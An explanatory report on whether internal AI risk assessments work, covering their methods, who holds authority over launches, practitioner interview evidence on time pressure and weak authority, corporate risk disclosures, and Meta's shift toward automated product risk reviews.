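# Do internal AI risk assessments work? Who owns them, when they are done, and what tools can detect

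## What an internal AI risk assessment is and how its effect can be judged

In an internal AI risk assessment, an organisation examines what harm an AI system it builds or uses could do, how likely that harm is, and what to do about it. Software companies assess products before release, banks assess the models behind their lending, and some governments require their agencies to assess an AI system before using it. The assessment normally ends in a document and a decision to launch the system, change it, restrict its use or abandon it. Staff can complete every required form without affecting that decision, a failure known as paper compliance.

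### Neighbouring terms

Some governments use "AI risk assessment" and "AI impact assessment" to mean the same thing, while others separate them, according to *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024), a Future of Privacy Forum study that drew on more than 60 companies. Organisations that separate them disagree about how the two relate. In an impact assessment, assessors focus on how a system would affect people and communities, and how serious the effects would be. In a risk assessment, they also estimate how likely each harm is and decide how to respond, so the impact assessment often serves as an input.

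A model evaluation is narrower than a risk assessment. It tests what a model can do, or how it behaves, under conditions the tester sets. Testers might find that a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in two of every thousand attempts, but deciding whether that rate is tolerable for the product and its users is part of the risk assessment. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) add in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that organisational failures, such as weak access controls or poor oversight, are largely outside the scope of model evaluations.

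An audit is a check of a system or process against stated criteria by someone who did not build it. The auditor may be an employee or an outsider, which affects what they can see. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) points out that outsiders often have only a model's outputs to work with and tend to arrive after launch. Employees can look at training data and unfinished versions, but they share an interest with the company they are checking. An embedded assessor falls between the two, as an outside evaluator who is given employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. The term is used mostly in connection with frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

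### Where the practice comes from

The practice of assessing projects before approving them is older than AI. The US National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies since 1970 to write down the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead. Privacy officials later adapted these assessments to databases, and European data protection law has required a version for high-risk uses of personal data since 2018. The US Supreme Court held in 1989 that the environmental act requires agencies to look at a project's consequences but not to choose the less harmful option, a limit that matters for AI too.

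Banks adopted a similar practice because a faulty statistical model can lose a great deal of money. In 2011, US regulators issued guidance on how banks should check their models, a task the industry calls validation. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, explains that three agencies replaced that guidance on April 17, 2026. Under the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, validation generally comes before a model's first use. A bank with an urgent need may start earlier if it pays closer attention to the model's limitations and adds controls, such as limits on use. The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, and regulators will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it.

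In 2020, Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, drew on methods from aerospace, medical devices and finance to propose an internal audit for AI products. The audit has five stages, runs during development and ends before launch. In scoping, auditors review the product's intended use and who it might harm. In mapping, they work out who built what and interview the engineers. They then collect the documentation, test the system, and finally compare the results with the company's declared principles and agree on a plan of fixes with the engineers. The paper works through two hypothetical examples: a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile, and a tool that screens reports of child abuse. The photo booth goes ahead after changes, while the screening tool may be delayed or abandoned. The paper shows how such an audit could run, but it provides no evidence that one has ever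 stopped a product.

The most widely cited public framework is the voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote at the direction of Congress. EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework* summarises its four functions: govern (set policy and culture), map (put risks in context), measure (quantify them) and manage (act on them). NIST is now revising the framework. A White House plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. An organisation that takes its list of possible harms from the revised framework could end up with a shorter list.

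### The steps, with one example

Suppose a retail chain builds a tool that scores applications for shop jobs and puts them in order. Recruiters read only the top fifth.

The team **describes the system and its use**, recording what the tool does, which data it learned from (here, ten years of the chain's own hiring records), who will use it and how. Recruiters stop reading after the top fifth, which may matter more than anything in the code because a low score then means rejection. Raji and colleagues recommend interviewing the engineers at this point, since choices that look sensible individually can cause problems together. This step is harder for a company that buys its software, and many of the companies Berrick consulted had trouble getting this information from suppliers.

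**The team lists possible harms.** Old hiring records reflect the preferences of past managers. If those managers disliked gaps in employment, the tool may mark down people who took time off to raise children, most of them women. It may also misread unusual CV layouts or leak personal data. One common method is Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, in which engineers ask how each part of a design could fail and what would follow. Teams may also use assessment tools, which are software that does part of the job, such as a fairness toolkit, an automated test suite, or a language model that suggests harms. Raji and colleagues want people from affected groups to take part, because builders cannot easily see their own assumptions. Omissions do the most damage at this step, because a harm that nobody lists gets no score, safeguard or test.

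**Estimate likelihood and severity.** NIST's *Govern*, part of a playbook that accompanies the framework, gives the usual rule:

risk ≈ impact × likelihood

On scales of one to five, the team might give the career-gap problem a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 3, which multiply to a score of 12. A leak of every application might get a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 5, for a score of 5. But a harmless glitch that happens daily also scores 5 (likelihood 5, impact 1), so readers who see only the score cannot tell the two apart. The likelihood and impact ratings are also judgements. Raji and colleagues propose basing likelihood on how often a failure occurred when testers tried to provoke it. This is better than guessing, but it covers only the failures that testers thought to provoke.

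The team chooses two safeguards. It removes employment gaps from the data the tool scores and has recruiters read a random sample of low-ranked applications every week.

To test the changed tool, the team reruns last year's 2,000 applications, 1,200 from men and 800 from women. The original tool put 288 men and 112 women in the top fifth, or 24 percent of the men and 14 percent of the women. The changed tool puts 252 men and 148 women there, or 21 and 18.5 percent, so the gap falls from 10 percentage points to 2.5. The team learns nothing about disabled applicants, because the chain never recorded disability. NIST advises organisations to document the risks they will not measure and the reason. Without that note, "we found no evidence of a problem" can easily be reported to a director as "there is no problem".

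Someone must then **accept or refuse the residual risk**, which is whatever risk remains after the safeguards. Here, that is the 2.5 points and the blank entry for disability. No formula determines whether it is acceptable. Raji and colleagues ask how close to parity a classifier must come, and note that safety engineers usually define a threshold of tolerable risk, while AI ethics has not yet established one. Many of the companies in Berrick's study also found it hard to tell whether they had reduced a risk to an acceptable level. NIST's *Manage* function makes deciding whether to proceed a separate step. Many organisations attach this decision to a launch gate, which a system may not pass until it meets stated conditions and someone has signed off.

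**Monitor.** Next year the chain opens a warehouse and uses the same tool to hire drivers. An article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists such changes among the reasons for an unscheduled reassessment, along with model updates, security breaches and bad feedback from users. Here too, monitoring misses some errors, because the chain sees only how the people it hired perform and never learns which rejected candidates would have been good.

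### Who does the work, and who can say no

Large organisations often divide risk work into three lines, a model that the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) maintains. The team that builds or runs the system manages its risks. A separate risk function, such as compliance, advises and challenges that team. Internal audit checks both and answers to the board. The IIA issued a new version of the model in July 2026. Mims (2026) reports in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the core structure is the same.

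In the IIA's earlier paper, the people who deliver the product remain responsible for managing risk, no matter how many specialists support them. The risk function is also part of management and is "never fully independent" of it. Internal auditors are independent, and they stay so by keeping out of management decisions. An auditor who could veto launches could hardly give the board a neutral opinion on whether the launch process works. Raji and colleagues describe a less strict form of internal audit, in which auditors sometimes write missing documents themselves and help plan the repairs. By the IIA's standard, those auditors could not then vouch for the results.

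So the power to stop a system has to belong to management, and preferably to one person. An accountable owner is the named person who answers for the assessment and has the power to delay, change or stop the system. At the retail chain this might be the head of recruitment. An ethicist or lawyer who dislikes the 2.5-point gap can write a memo, but the launch goes ahead unless somebody acts on it. The owner can keep the tool off by declining to sign, and can order another month of tests or a trial in ten shops, which an adviser can only request. Bank regulators apply the same idea to critics. In their 2026 text, "effective challenge" requires expertise, independence and the standing to bring about change. In 2011 the Federal Reserve described it as a combination of "incentives, competence, and influence".

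The owner usually wants the launch to go ahead. The head of recruitment, for example, probably asked for the tool. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) collects criticisms of the scheme from bankers and scholars, including that staff close to the product have often had incentives to put profit ahead of lower risk. Risk functions can adopt the views of the people they oversee, and may see only what those people choose to show them. Responsibility is also diluted as more people share it. Internal audit does not fully solve these problems because senior management can capture it, as *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) acknowledges while arguing for one. A sign-off is therefore more credible when the signer could have refused without serious damage to their career.

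### Four questions for any case

1. Was the assessment finished before the decision?
2. Did someone able to stop the system sign it?
3. Did it change anything?
4. Did harms appear later that it should have caught?

The first depends on the date of the real decision, which may come well before launch. Once a company has announced a release date or signed a contract, assessors can still get a warning label added, but they will struggle to get a model retrained. The second depends on authority, so the signature of a committee that can only recommend does not count.

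Change is harder to interpret. An assessment that changed nothing may have found a sound system, so one unchanged launch is weak evidence that assessments have no effect. A hundred in a row would be stronger evidence. Assessments can also have an early effect that leaves no record, as when a team drops an idea because it expects a hard review. Some changes are only cosmetic. For example, the retail chain could add a paragraph about fairness to its careers page and record that as a safeguard.

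People most want to know whether an assessment reduced later harm, but this is the hardest question to answer because prevented harm leaves no trace. If the chain fixes its tool, nobody loses an interview over a career gap and nobody complains. There would also be no complaints if the flaw had never existed, or if rejected applicants never learned that software had ranked them. A low count of reported harms is therefore about equally consistent with a good assessment, a harmless product and poor monitoring. The chain can at least run both versions of the tool on the same applications and count 36 more women in the top fifth with the fixed version. A company cannot do this for a chatbot whose users come to depend on it over several months, because those users cannot repeat the same months with a different version.

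In the 2022 paper, Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines scheme reduces risk, although 75 percent of respondents in a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals that he cites said their organisation followed it. The closest was a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, which compared audited and unaudited units of the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk. This is weak evidence, because an audit can make managers feel safer even if the risk has not fallen. Schuett attributes the lack of studies partly to differences in how companies set up the lines and partly to the impossibility of running randomised trials on organisations. The second explanation may be too pessimistic. A company with hundreds of minor launches a year could give a randomly chosen half of them a fuller review, then compare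 complaints and rollbacks between the two groups. A large, one-off system allows no such comparison, so the best evidence is in the working records of earlier drafts, postponed dates and refused launches.

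## What people who do this work report about time, authority and incentives

Companies seldom publish earlier drafts of their risk assessments or disclose launches they refused, so most of what outsiders know about internal assessments comes from researchers who ask the people doing them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 such studies. "Responsible AI" is the industry's name for work on fairness, privacy, transparency and safety, including risk assessment and related tasks such as staff training and documentation.

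The reviewers searched computer science databases and journals in other fields, then followed citations until they found nothing new. They kept peer-reviewed studies of people working in industry from 2018 to August 2025, and left out papers that only tested a tool. Two-thirds of the papers date from 2023 or later. Researchers held interviews for 106 of the papers, with 27 participants on average. They used surveys for 28 and workshops for 26, with some overlap, and only two papers reported controlled experiments. This mix of methods is suited to studying what gets in an assessor's way, but it can hardly show whether an assessment prevented harm.

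### More staff and more procedure since 2023

In the oldest studies, people usually tested a system for bias because they personally cared about it or because outsiders had already complained. *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018) drew on interviews with 35 practitioners on 25 product teams at 10 large companies and a survey of another 267. Deng and colleagues count it among several studies in which teams reacted to outside reports of bias instead of looking for it beforehand. In another early study, Metcalf, Moss and boyd found that staff were instructed to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities".

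Researchers who went into companies after 2023 describe more orderly practices. They met people with job titles such as AI ethics specialist, and teams with an established procedure for fairness testing. Good documentation is now a performance target for some practitioners, whereas earlier ones wrote it in their own time, if at all. Companies have also adopted internal policies with compulsory checklists and internal audits. Some leading firms require a system to meet set risk thresholds before deployment, but Deng and colleagues don't report how often systems fail to meet them.

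The most direct evidence of change comes from Emmanuelle Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They described a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. Most other comparisons are between different people. Researchers who recruit fairness specialists will hear about fairness procedures, so part of the reported progress may come from the choice of interviewees.

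### Reviews that start late

But Deng and colleagues found more than 120 papers reporting that companies prioritize building and releasing products over responsible AI work. This is a count of papers, so it doesn't show what share of companies do this.

Assessors often have to work within a timetable and budget that a model or product team has already set. AI professionals interviewed by Lancaster and colleagues (2024) named unreasonable time limits as a key obstacle. Under such limits, practitioners often checked for bias only superficially. The problem was worse at start-ups than at large companies, because a firm that may run out of money in a few months has little to spare for a bias assessment.

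For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. These workers reported good experiences when a product team consulted them early enough for their suggestions to change the idea. But teams often came to them after training a model and shortly before deploying it, and then scrambled to fix whatever they still could. At the retail chain in the earlier example, an early reviewer could simply have asked the team to leave employment gaps out of the data, but in the last week the same request would mean changing the model and running another round of tests.

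Product teams told one interviewee, whom Ali and colleagues call Sam, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch," though they were not hostile. The researchers attribute this pressure to executives who set launch dates with investors in mind, and to company values such as Meta's "move fast" and Amazon's "bias for action".

Specialists in measurement made much the same complaint two years later. For *Pragmatic Fairness*, Smith, Burke and Fiesler (2025) interviewed 21 fairness experts from universities and companies, mainly about recommender systems (software that picks songs, posts or products for each user). Smith's doctoral dissertation, *Measuring the Immeasurable* (2025), reports more of these interviews. Modelling teams had told one expert that they had no capacity that quarter and that the evaluators should come back in three to six months. The expert thought this reasonable,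 and it may be for a team with a full schedule, but if the product launches in the meantime, the evaluation can only inform the next version. Another expert pointed out that nobody can try a model on 4,000 people from every country in the two weeks before it ships, so user studies tend to be very small.

Deng and colleagues cite studies in which nobody was clearly responsible for documentation, standards differed from team to team, and records fell behind as engineers changed the model. Many practitioners feared that their own process was becoming a box-ticking exercise, and they blamed a lack of time and staff. So even assessors acting in good faith may do no more than fill in the template when they are short of time.

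### Advice without authority

Assessors also need authority, because more time would not help them if the product team could ignore them. A former engineer in the study by Ali and colleagues said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if an ethical problem stood in the way of a launch. Interviewees wanted executives to make early reviews compulsory and to give ethics workers the power to require changes. Most had to rely on persuasion. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help make a better product. Another found out who had the most influence on a team and made sure that person came to the presentation.

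Persuasion sometimes worked, depending on the people involved. Ethics workers put their effort into teams that welcomed them, and some gave up on teams that were indifferent or annoyed. This is understandable when time is limited, but it probably means that the teams that least need reviews get the most thorough ones. The researchers also spoke to a director at a large technology company who had never consulted its fairness team and saw no need to, since launches already had their own reviews. Academics had repeatedly criticised the director's part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

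Influence that rests on personal contacts is also easy to lose. An intern in the same study had three managers in three months because the company kept reorganising, and could not find out which projects earlier staff had already tried. Another interviewee, who had started a company's AI ethics work, left that work after realising that if a problem surfaced close to launch, they would have to tell the team to stop, with no protection against the consequences. The interviewee said people in that position were often too junior to make such decisions.

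Auditors have similar trouble. In a 2022 survey by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 80 percent of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that the client or employer did not carry out. The figure doesn't show how often this happens, because an auditor with only one such recommendation out of fifty would also say yes. Some companies have set up review boards for algorithms to give critics more influence. Deng and colleagues report that these boards are still fairly rare, and that many lack clear authority or a fixed place in the development process.

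The experts whom Smith interviewed described a less visible limit on their power. Someone more senior often chose the definition of fairness and the criterion for success. Several experts then worked to a rule of this form:

maximise fairness, subject to: loss of performance ≤ a set limit

One described a possible limit of a fraction of a percent on the drop in engagement, a measure of how much people use a feed. Under this rule no system can fail. The team launches the fairest version that stays within the limit, however unfair that version is. A launch gate turns the rule around:

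maximise performance, subject to: unfairness ≤ a set limit

Suppose the retail chain's best fix, which cuts the gap between men and women to 2.5 percentage points, makes the tool too inaccurate for the recruitment department, and the fairest version the department will accept has a gap of 7 points. Under the experts' rule, the chain launches at 7 points. With a gate set at 4 points, it either accepts the less accurate tool or launches nothing. Smith suggests that the gate might be the ideal, and defends the experts' rule as a practical way to make some progress in a company that puts business goals first. This defence fairly describes what an evaluator without authority can achieve, but the experts' rule gives the evaluator no way to recommend against a launch.

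### Why a willing team may still skip the review

Few interviewees described colleagues who did not care. One ethics worker in the study by Ali and colleagues said that everybody she approached was happy to help. But companies judged and promoted staff based on launches and measures such as revenue and monthly users, and problems arose when helping conflicted with those goals. An expert in Smith's study described colleagues who believed in fairness work but could not see how to fit it in alongside the work that would get them promoted.

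A simple calculation shows how this can stop an assessment that would be worth the money. Suppose that a team weighs up only the costs that fall on itself. It will delay a launch for an assessment only if

chance of harm × share the assessment would prevent × loss × share of the loss the team bears > cost of delay

In an invented example, a product has a 2 percent chance of causing a harm that would cost the firm $50 million. An assessment would halve that risk but delay the launch, at a cost of $200,000. The assessment is worth 0.02 × 0.5 × $50 million = $500,000 to the firm, so the firm should wait for it. But the team bears only 10 percent of the loss, perhaps through a smaller budget or a worse reputation, because other departments pay for the lawyers and the compensation. The assessment is therefore worth only $50,000 to the team, which is less than the delay would cost, so the team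 launches without it.

| Who decides | Share of loss borne | Value of the assessment | Cost of delay | Does delay pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm, just before launch | 100% | $500,000 | $200,000 | Yes |
| The team, just before launch | 10% | $50,000 | $200,000 | No |
| The team, during early design | 10% | $50,000 | $30,000 | Yes |
| The firm, if the chance of harm is 0.5% | 100% | $125,000 | $200,000 | No |

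Waiting would make sense for the team only if it bore more than 40 percent of the loss. A company can address this by giving the decision to someone who answers for the whole loss, which is the purpose of an accountable owner. It can also start the assessment earlier. In the third row, the same team with the same narrow interest agrees to the assessment because changing a design costs less than postponing a launch.

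The last row may matter most in practice, because nobody knows the chance of harm. With these numbers, delay benefits the firm only if that chance is above 0.8 percent. A firm with 100 similar launches behind it would expect about two such harms if the true chance were 2 percent, and either none or one if it were 0.5 percent. Its own history could easily fit both figures, so whichever side has the burden of proof loses the argument. An intern at a company that made its money from engagement told Ali and colleagues that the job was to find evidence that the firm would lose more by leaving its platform as it was than by slowing it down. The intern never saw evidence that strong, and without it the company carried on as before.

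The calculation also leaves out losses to people outside the firm. If the retail chain's tool wrongly rejects a mother who took three years off, she loses the wages. The $50 million doesn't include her loss unless a court, a regulator or a newspaper makes the chain pay for it.

### How far to trust the interviews

Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported, and most of it comes from people who work on AI ethics. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals to get 25 interviews. Many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Only four of the 25 interviewees worked on AI without a focus on ethics. Product managers might say that the ethics team held up a launch over something trivial. Deng and colleagues list product managers, lawyers and executives among the people researchers have studied too little.

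The samples are also mostly Western. Only nine of the 161 papers included participants from Asia. The review is inconsistent about what share of papers included Americans, giving about 80 percent in one passage and about 38 percent in another.

Many of the researchers work for the companies in question. Five of the nine reviewers are at Microsoft Research, and all nine have written papers that met their own criteria for inclusion. One of the four researchers who wrote the study of ethics workers is at Google. At least three of the five who wrote Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2021), *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, an earlier study in the same collection, were at Microsoft. According to Smith's summary, that study found that business needs often drive decisions about fairness. Employees have little to gain from publishing such a conclusion about their own industry, which makes the complaints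 somewhat more believable. The researchers' ties to these companies should also make readers a little more careful about the reported progress.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) adds support from outside AI by drawing lessons from earlier technological disasters. The hazards it lists include a "permanent rush culture", misaligned incentives and symbolic compliance, and its remedies include senior posts for safety staff and rewards for persistent critics. But a study of disasters has its own bias, because it leaves out organisations that rushed without causing one.

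The evidence that assessments often come late and carry little authority is fairly strong, because many researchers have heard it in different companies over six years. How much harm gets through as a result is still unknown, and this is the largest gap in the evidence. An assessor who complains of having two weeks may still find every serious problem, and having six months doesn't guarantee finding them. Some practitioners also misuse fairness toolkits, which extra time alone would not fix. Only a comparison of fuller and lighter reviews, of the kind described earlier, could show how much difference the time makes. Most of the studies also deal with predictive or traditional machine learning and don't focus specifically on generative AI. Deng and colleagues call for research inside frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where they suspect that speed and high stakes create distinct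 problems.

### What large companies tell the public

When insiders are hard to reach, researchers can instead read what their companies publish. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did this in *Unmitigated?* for 200 of the world's largest listed companies: the top 100 by market value and 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and checked them against a list of 24 AI risks. A language model did the first coding and people checked every result. A company got credit for a risk if it publicly acknowledged that the risk existed or mattered, even if it described no response.

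Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. The researchers estimate that 62 percent of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, plus or minus about eight points. Discrimination was the most commonly acknowledged risk, mentioned by 41 of the top 100. None of the 100 acknowledged the danger of developers racing to release AI at the expense of safety, though assessors describe something similar inside companies. Of the 13 that develop general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged discrimination and 2 acknowledged that AI systems might act against human goals. Overall, companies were no more likely to mention the risks that a panel of 272 experts had rated most severe than other risks.

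The researchers had also hoped to match each safeguard to the risk it was meant to reduce, but the companies gave too little detail. Of the top 100, 71 described some safeguard and 68 acknowledged some risk, so at least three described safeguards without acknowledging any risk.

The 62 percent is best read as a measure of how little an investor or regulator can learn from outside. The share of companies that neglect AI risk might be higher or lower, because what a company reports doesn't show how it behaves. A firm may examine its systems carefully and keep quiet, because it sees an advantage in secrecy or because a list of dangers invites criticism. Another may copy a paragraph about bias from a competitor's report and do nothing about bias. Saeri and colleagues make the same point, and cite research in which companies used environmental reports as a substitute for changing what they did.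 They emailed 178 companies to ask for corrections, and 16 replied. The sample did not include OpenAI or Anthropic because neither was publicly listed at the time.

### What laws and customers are reported to change

Practitioners told researchers that the law was one of their best arguments. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners got money and staff more easily when they could present an assessment as a condition of doing business in a regulated market, especially in companies that already had a strong legal department. A pending law could also help, as firms wrote policies and created posts in advance. Privacy, the area with the most established law, came first in all four surveys that asked practitioners to rank their concerns. In the calculation above, a possible fine raises the loss. A rule that forbids launching without an assessment has a stronger effect, because the team can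 no longer save the $200,000 by skipping it.

Customer demand affects the team more directly. Two studies in the review, by Gutierrez Lopez and Halford (2025) and by Schor and colleagues (2024), found that work on explaining AI decisions gained support once customers visibly wanted it. Practitioners have long argued that responsible AI protects a company's reputation over the years, but a team sees a lost sale in its own figures that quarter, whereas reputation belongs to the whole firm. However, customers ask for what they can see. A shop that licenses a hiring tool may want to know why it ranked one applicant above another, but the lowest-ranked applicant is not a customer, so their concerns don't create the same demand.

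Legal pressure can also lead companies to produce more paperwork. In studies of finance, healthcare and human resources, where discrimination law already applied, companies often listed fairness testing as a formal requirement but rarely assigned people who knew how to do it. Deng and colleagues compare this with the legal scholar Lauren Edelman's work on how American employers responded to civil rights law by expanding their personnel departments and procedures. Courts accepted the procedures as evidence of diligence, even where employers treated people much as before.

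Better evidence that a reporting rule can change conduct comes from another field. After the United Kingdom required listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut them by about 8 percent relative to European competitors, according to a 2021 study that Saeri and colleagues cite. But emissions are measured in tonnes, so outsiders can compare them from year to year. AI risk has no such unit, and under the current version of the Hiroshima AI Process framework, a voluntary international reporting scheme, a company can describe its whole process for managing AI risk without naming any risks.

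## Meta's product risk reviews and their automation

Each month, Meta reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices before release, according to its *Privacy progress update*. For years, products could not launch until human assessors approved them. In 2025 the company gave product teams more say over which risks to accept, and began replacing most of the human reviews with a questionnaire and an automatic reply. Journalists obtained internal documents about both changes, so outsiders know more about Meta's process than about most companies' reviews, but they still don't know whether it catches more or fewer problems than before.

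### Reviews that launches had to wait for

In 2012, Facebook reached a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, over the company's handling of personal information. Current and former employees told the US broadcaster NPR that the settlement made privacy reviews of products compulsory (Allyn and Bond, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, 2025).

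A second settlement followed in 2019, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. It imposed a $5 billion penalty and requires the company to review every new or modified product for privacy risks before release and to document its decisions. An independent assessor examines the privacy programme, and a committee of independent directors oversees it. But neither the FTC nor the assessor approves individual launches, so Meta has a good deal of freedom in how it carries out the reviews.

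The reviews expanded from privacy to include whether a feature could harm minors or help spread misleading and toxic content. Assessors had to approve every update before it went out to Meta's billions of users. People did nearly all of this work, which one employee close to the process described to Allyn and Bond as providing "the human perspective of how things can go wrong."

Unlike most of the ethics workers in the previous section, these assessors could hold up a launch without first persuading the product team.

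### Product teams get the final say

In February 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported on an internal Meta post that reduced privacy teams' authority to delay launches. Product teams would have the final say over which privacy risks were acceptable and whether to release a product. Executives said the reviews had slowed launches.

Meta replied in a statement to Social Media Today that it was not relaxing any of its data controls and had invested more than $8 billion in its privacy programme. This does not contradict the report, because a company can keep all its data rules and still change who decides whether a product meets them.

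Meta could have handed this decision to product teams without any AI, and doing so has some merit. The IIA's three lines model also makes the people who deliver a product responsible for its risks, and managers may take more care when they cannot blame the privacy team for approving a launch. However, the team that wants to launch now makes a decision that used to need the agreement of an assessor who gained nothing from the launch.

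Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not judge them mainly on privacy. Meta evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch products, but it also describes privacy as "a core component of performance evaluation" for its engineers. Krieger's and Meta's accounts may both be true, so the important question is whether privacy or launch speed counts for more when a privacy problem threatens a launch date.

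### The questionnaire and the "instant decision"

Three months after the report on privacy teams, Allyn and Bond revealed that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments. They had seen a slide that set out the new process:

1. The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project.
2. In most cases it receives an "instant decision", which lists the areas of risk and the requirements the project must meet.
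3. The team makes any changes it needs and verifies that it has met the requirements.
4. The product launches.

A person reviews a project only in some cases, for example if it involves a new kind of risk or its team wants more feedback, and the team decides whether that review happens. Meta was already expanding the automated review system in April and May 2025. The European Union is a partial exception, because Meta's European headquarters in Ireland still controls decisions about products and user data in the EU.

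Meta objected to NPR's description. It told Fortune (2025) that it used technology for "low-risk decisions" and kept human experts for novel or complex issues, but it neither confirmed nor denied the details. Rob Sherman, the company's deputy chief privacy officer, said in a discussion hosted by the IAPP that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." He said staff had worked out which parts of their existing decisions they could write down in advance, and had a system apply them. For example, the system would check a new product against data deletion rules written by people, before a final human review. It would send people any issue that it flagged or that the rules did not cover.

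These accounts largely agree. Sherman confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision. NPR's documents showed that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people, and Sherman named AI governance and youth protection among the first areas for the new process. The accounts differ mainly on how a project reaches a human reviewer. On NPR's slide, the product team decides whether to request a review, whereas in Sherman's version the system passes the project on. Meta may well use both routes, but a team in a hurry may not ask for a review, and a system cannot flag a risk that none of its questions or rules cover.

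Suppose a team adds a map of nearby friends to a social app. In the questionnaire, the team truthfully answers whether the feature collects location data and how long it keeps the data. The system then requires the app to ask for permission and delete the data on request. The team complies and launches. None of the questions covers the risk that a violent former partner who is still on a user's friends list could use the map to find them, so nobody at the company considers it.

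People wrote every rule in this example, so the software made no risk decision in Sherman's sense, but it did determine that no expert would look at the map. Sherman's statement can therefore be accurate without contradicting NPR's main finding that most launches no longer get a human review by default.

### Job cuts, and a fuller account from Meta

In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk division, more than 100 of them according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), which cites the New York Times. Michel Protti, the chief compliance and privacy officer for products, told staff in a memo that replacing "bespoke, manual reviews" with a more automated process had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". People Matters reported that a spokesperson confirmed the cuts and the memo. The affected teams included product risk programme managers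 and a shared services group, according to GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce*. So it is unclear how many of the people who left had assessed products and how many had managed the review process.

*How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, March 2026) gives the fullest public description of the new system. The software fills in documents, finds the relevant requirements, scans product proposals and code for problems, and suggests fixes. Scanning a proposal for possible problems requires interpreting it, which goes beyond applying rules that people wrote in advance. Sherman's 2025 description doesn't fully cover this system.

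Protti's best argument is that the system flags problems "while code is written, not afterward", which could help with the late reviews described in the previous section. If the team with the map got a warning in its first week, it could drop exact locations and show only the city. But Meta could have introduced the scanning tool without taking authority away from its privacy teams, by still having an assessor approve each product at the end.

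Meta has several other arguments for automation:

- **Volume.** At 1,800 a month, the company carries out about 21,600 reviews a year. Experts often spent hours collecting information and filling in standard forms before a review could even start.
- **Consistency.** Two reviewers may treat similar products differently, while a written requirement applies to both in the same way. Hundreds of data protection laws around the world also keep changing, and Protti argues that software can monitor them and check products against them.
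- **Expert time.** Specialists can concentrate on difficult cases. When existing requirements don't cover a new product, as with some AI features, Meta refers critical decisions to senior experts and then turns their decisions into new requirements.
- **Checks afterwards.** Meta told NPR that it audits the automated decisions on projects that no person assessed.

Some of this automation has support outside the company. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, because people can only do so much in a given time. She added that people must keep checks on these systems.

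Protti does not make clear how much checking people now do. He writes that in most cases AI does a first pass while experts are "double checking for accuracy", but also that the goal is for manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default". Experts may check every first pass, or only a sample, in which case most projects go out without a person reviewing them.

### What the critics expect to go wrong

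Krieger accepted that automation could streamline Meta's reviews, but warned that their quality would suffer if the company automated too much. He told Allyn and Bond that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks." A former executive expected more products to launch faster with less internal opposition, and more harm to result. Another former employee called the change almost "self-defeating" because outsiders examine every new Meta product closely and regularly find problems the company should have taken more seriously.

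Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, of the privacy group EPIC, make a more technical objection in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (2025). They argue that AI copies patterns in its training data, so a system trained on Meta's past approvals would learn to approve the same kinds of product. They also argue that such a system cannot identify new risks, though doing so is one of the main purposes of an assessment.

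I'd put it this way: the second claim is too strong as a general statement about AI.

A language model learns from far more than one company's files, and researchers can test whether it can list unfamiliar harms. The first claim fits a system trained on old decisions better than it fits Sherman's written rules, but the rules have a similar weakness. Because Meta turns its experts' decisions into requirements, one misjudgement can affect every later project of the same kind. Ten tired reviewers will not all make the same mistake, but a bad rule is easier to correct once somebody notices it.

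Human reviewers can also approve something plainly harmful, even when several specialists are involved. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji describe an internal policy that allowed Meta's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, as had the company's chief ethicist. Their own conclusion from the case is that leadership puts engagement before safety. A fair test of the automated process would compare it with the reviews people actually carried out, including their mistakes.

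### An illustration of triage

Triage means sorting cases so that people review only the ones that seem to need it. In the numbers below, the total is close to Meta's yearly volume, and the share that people review matches the plan NPR reported. The other numbers are invented.

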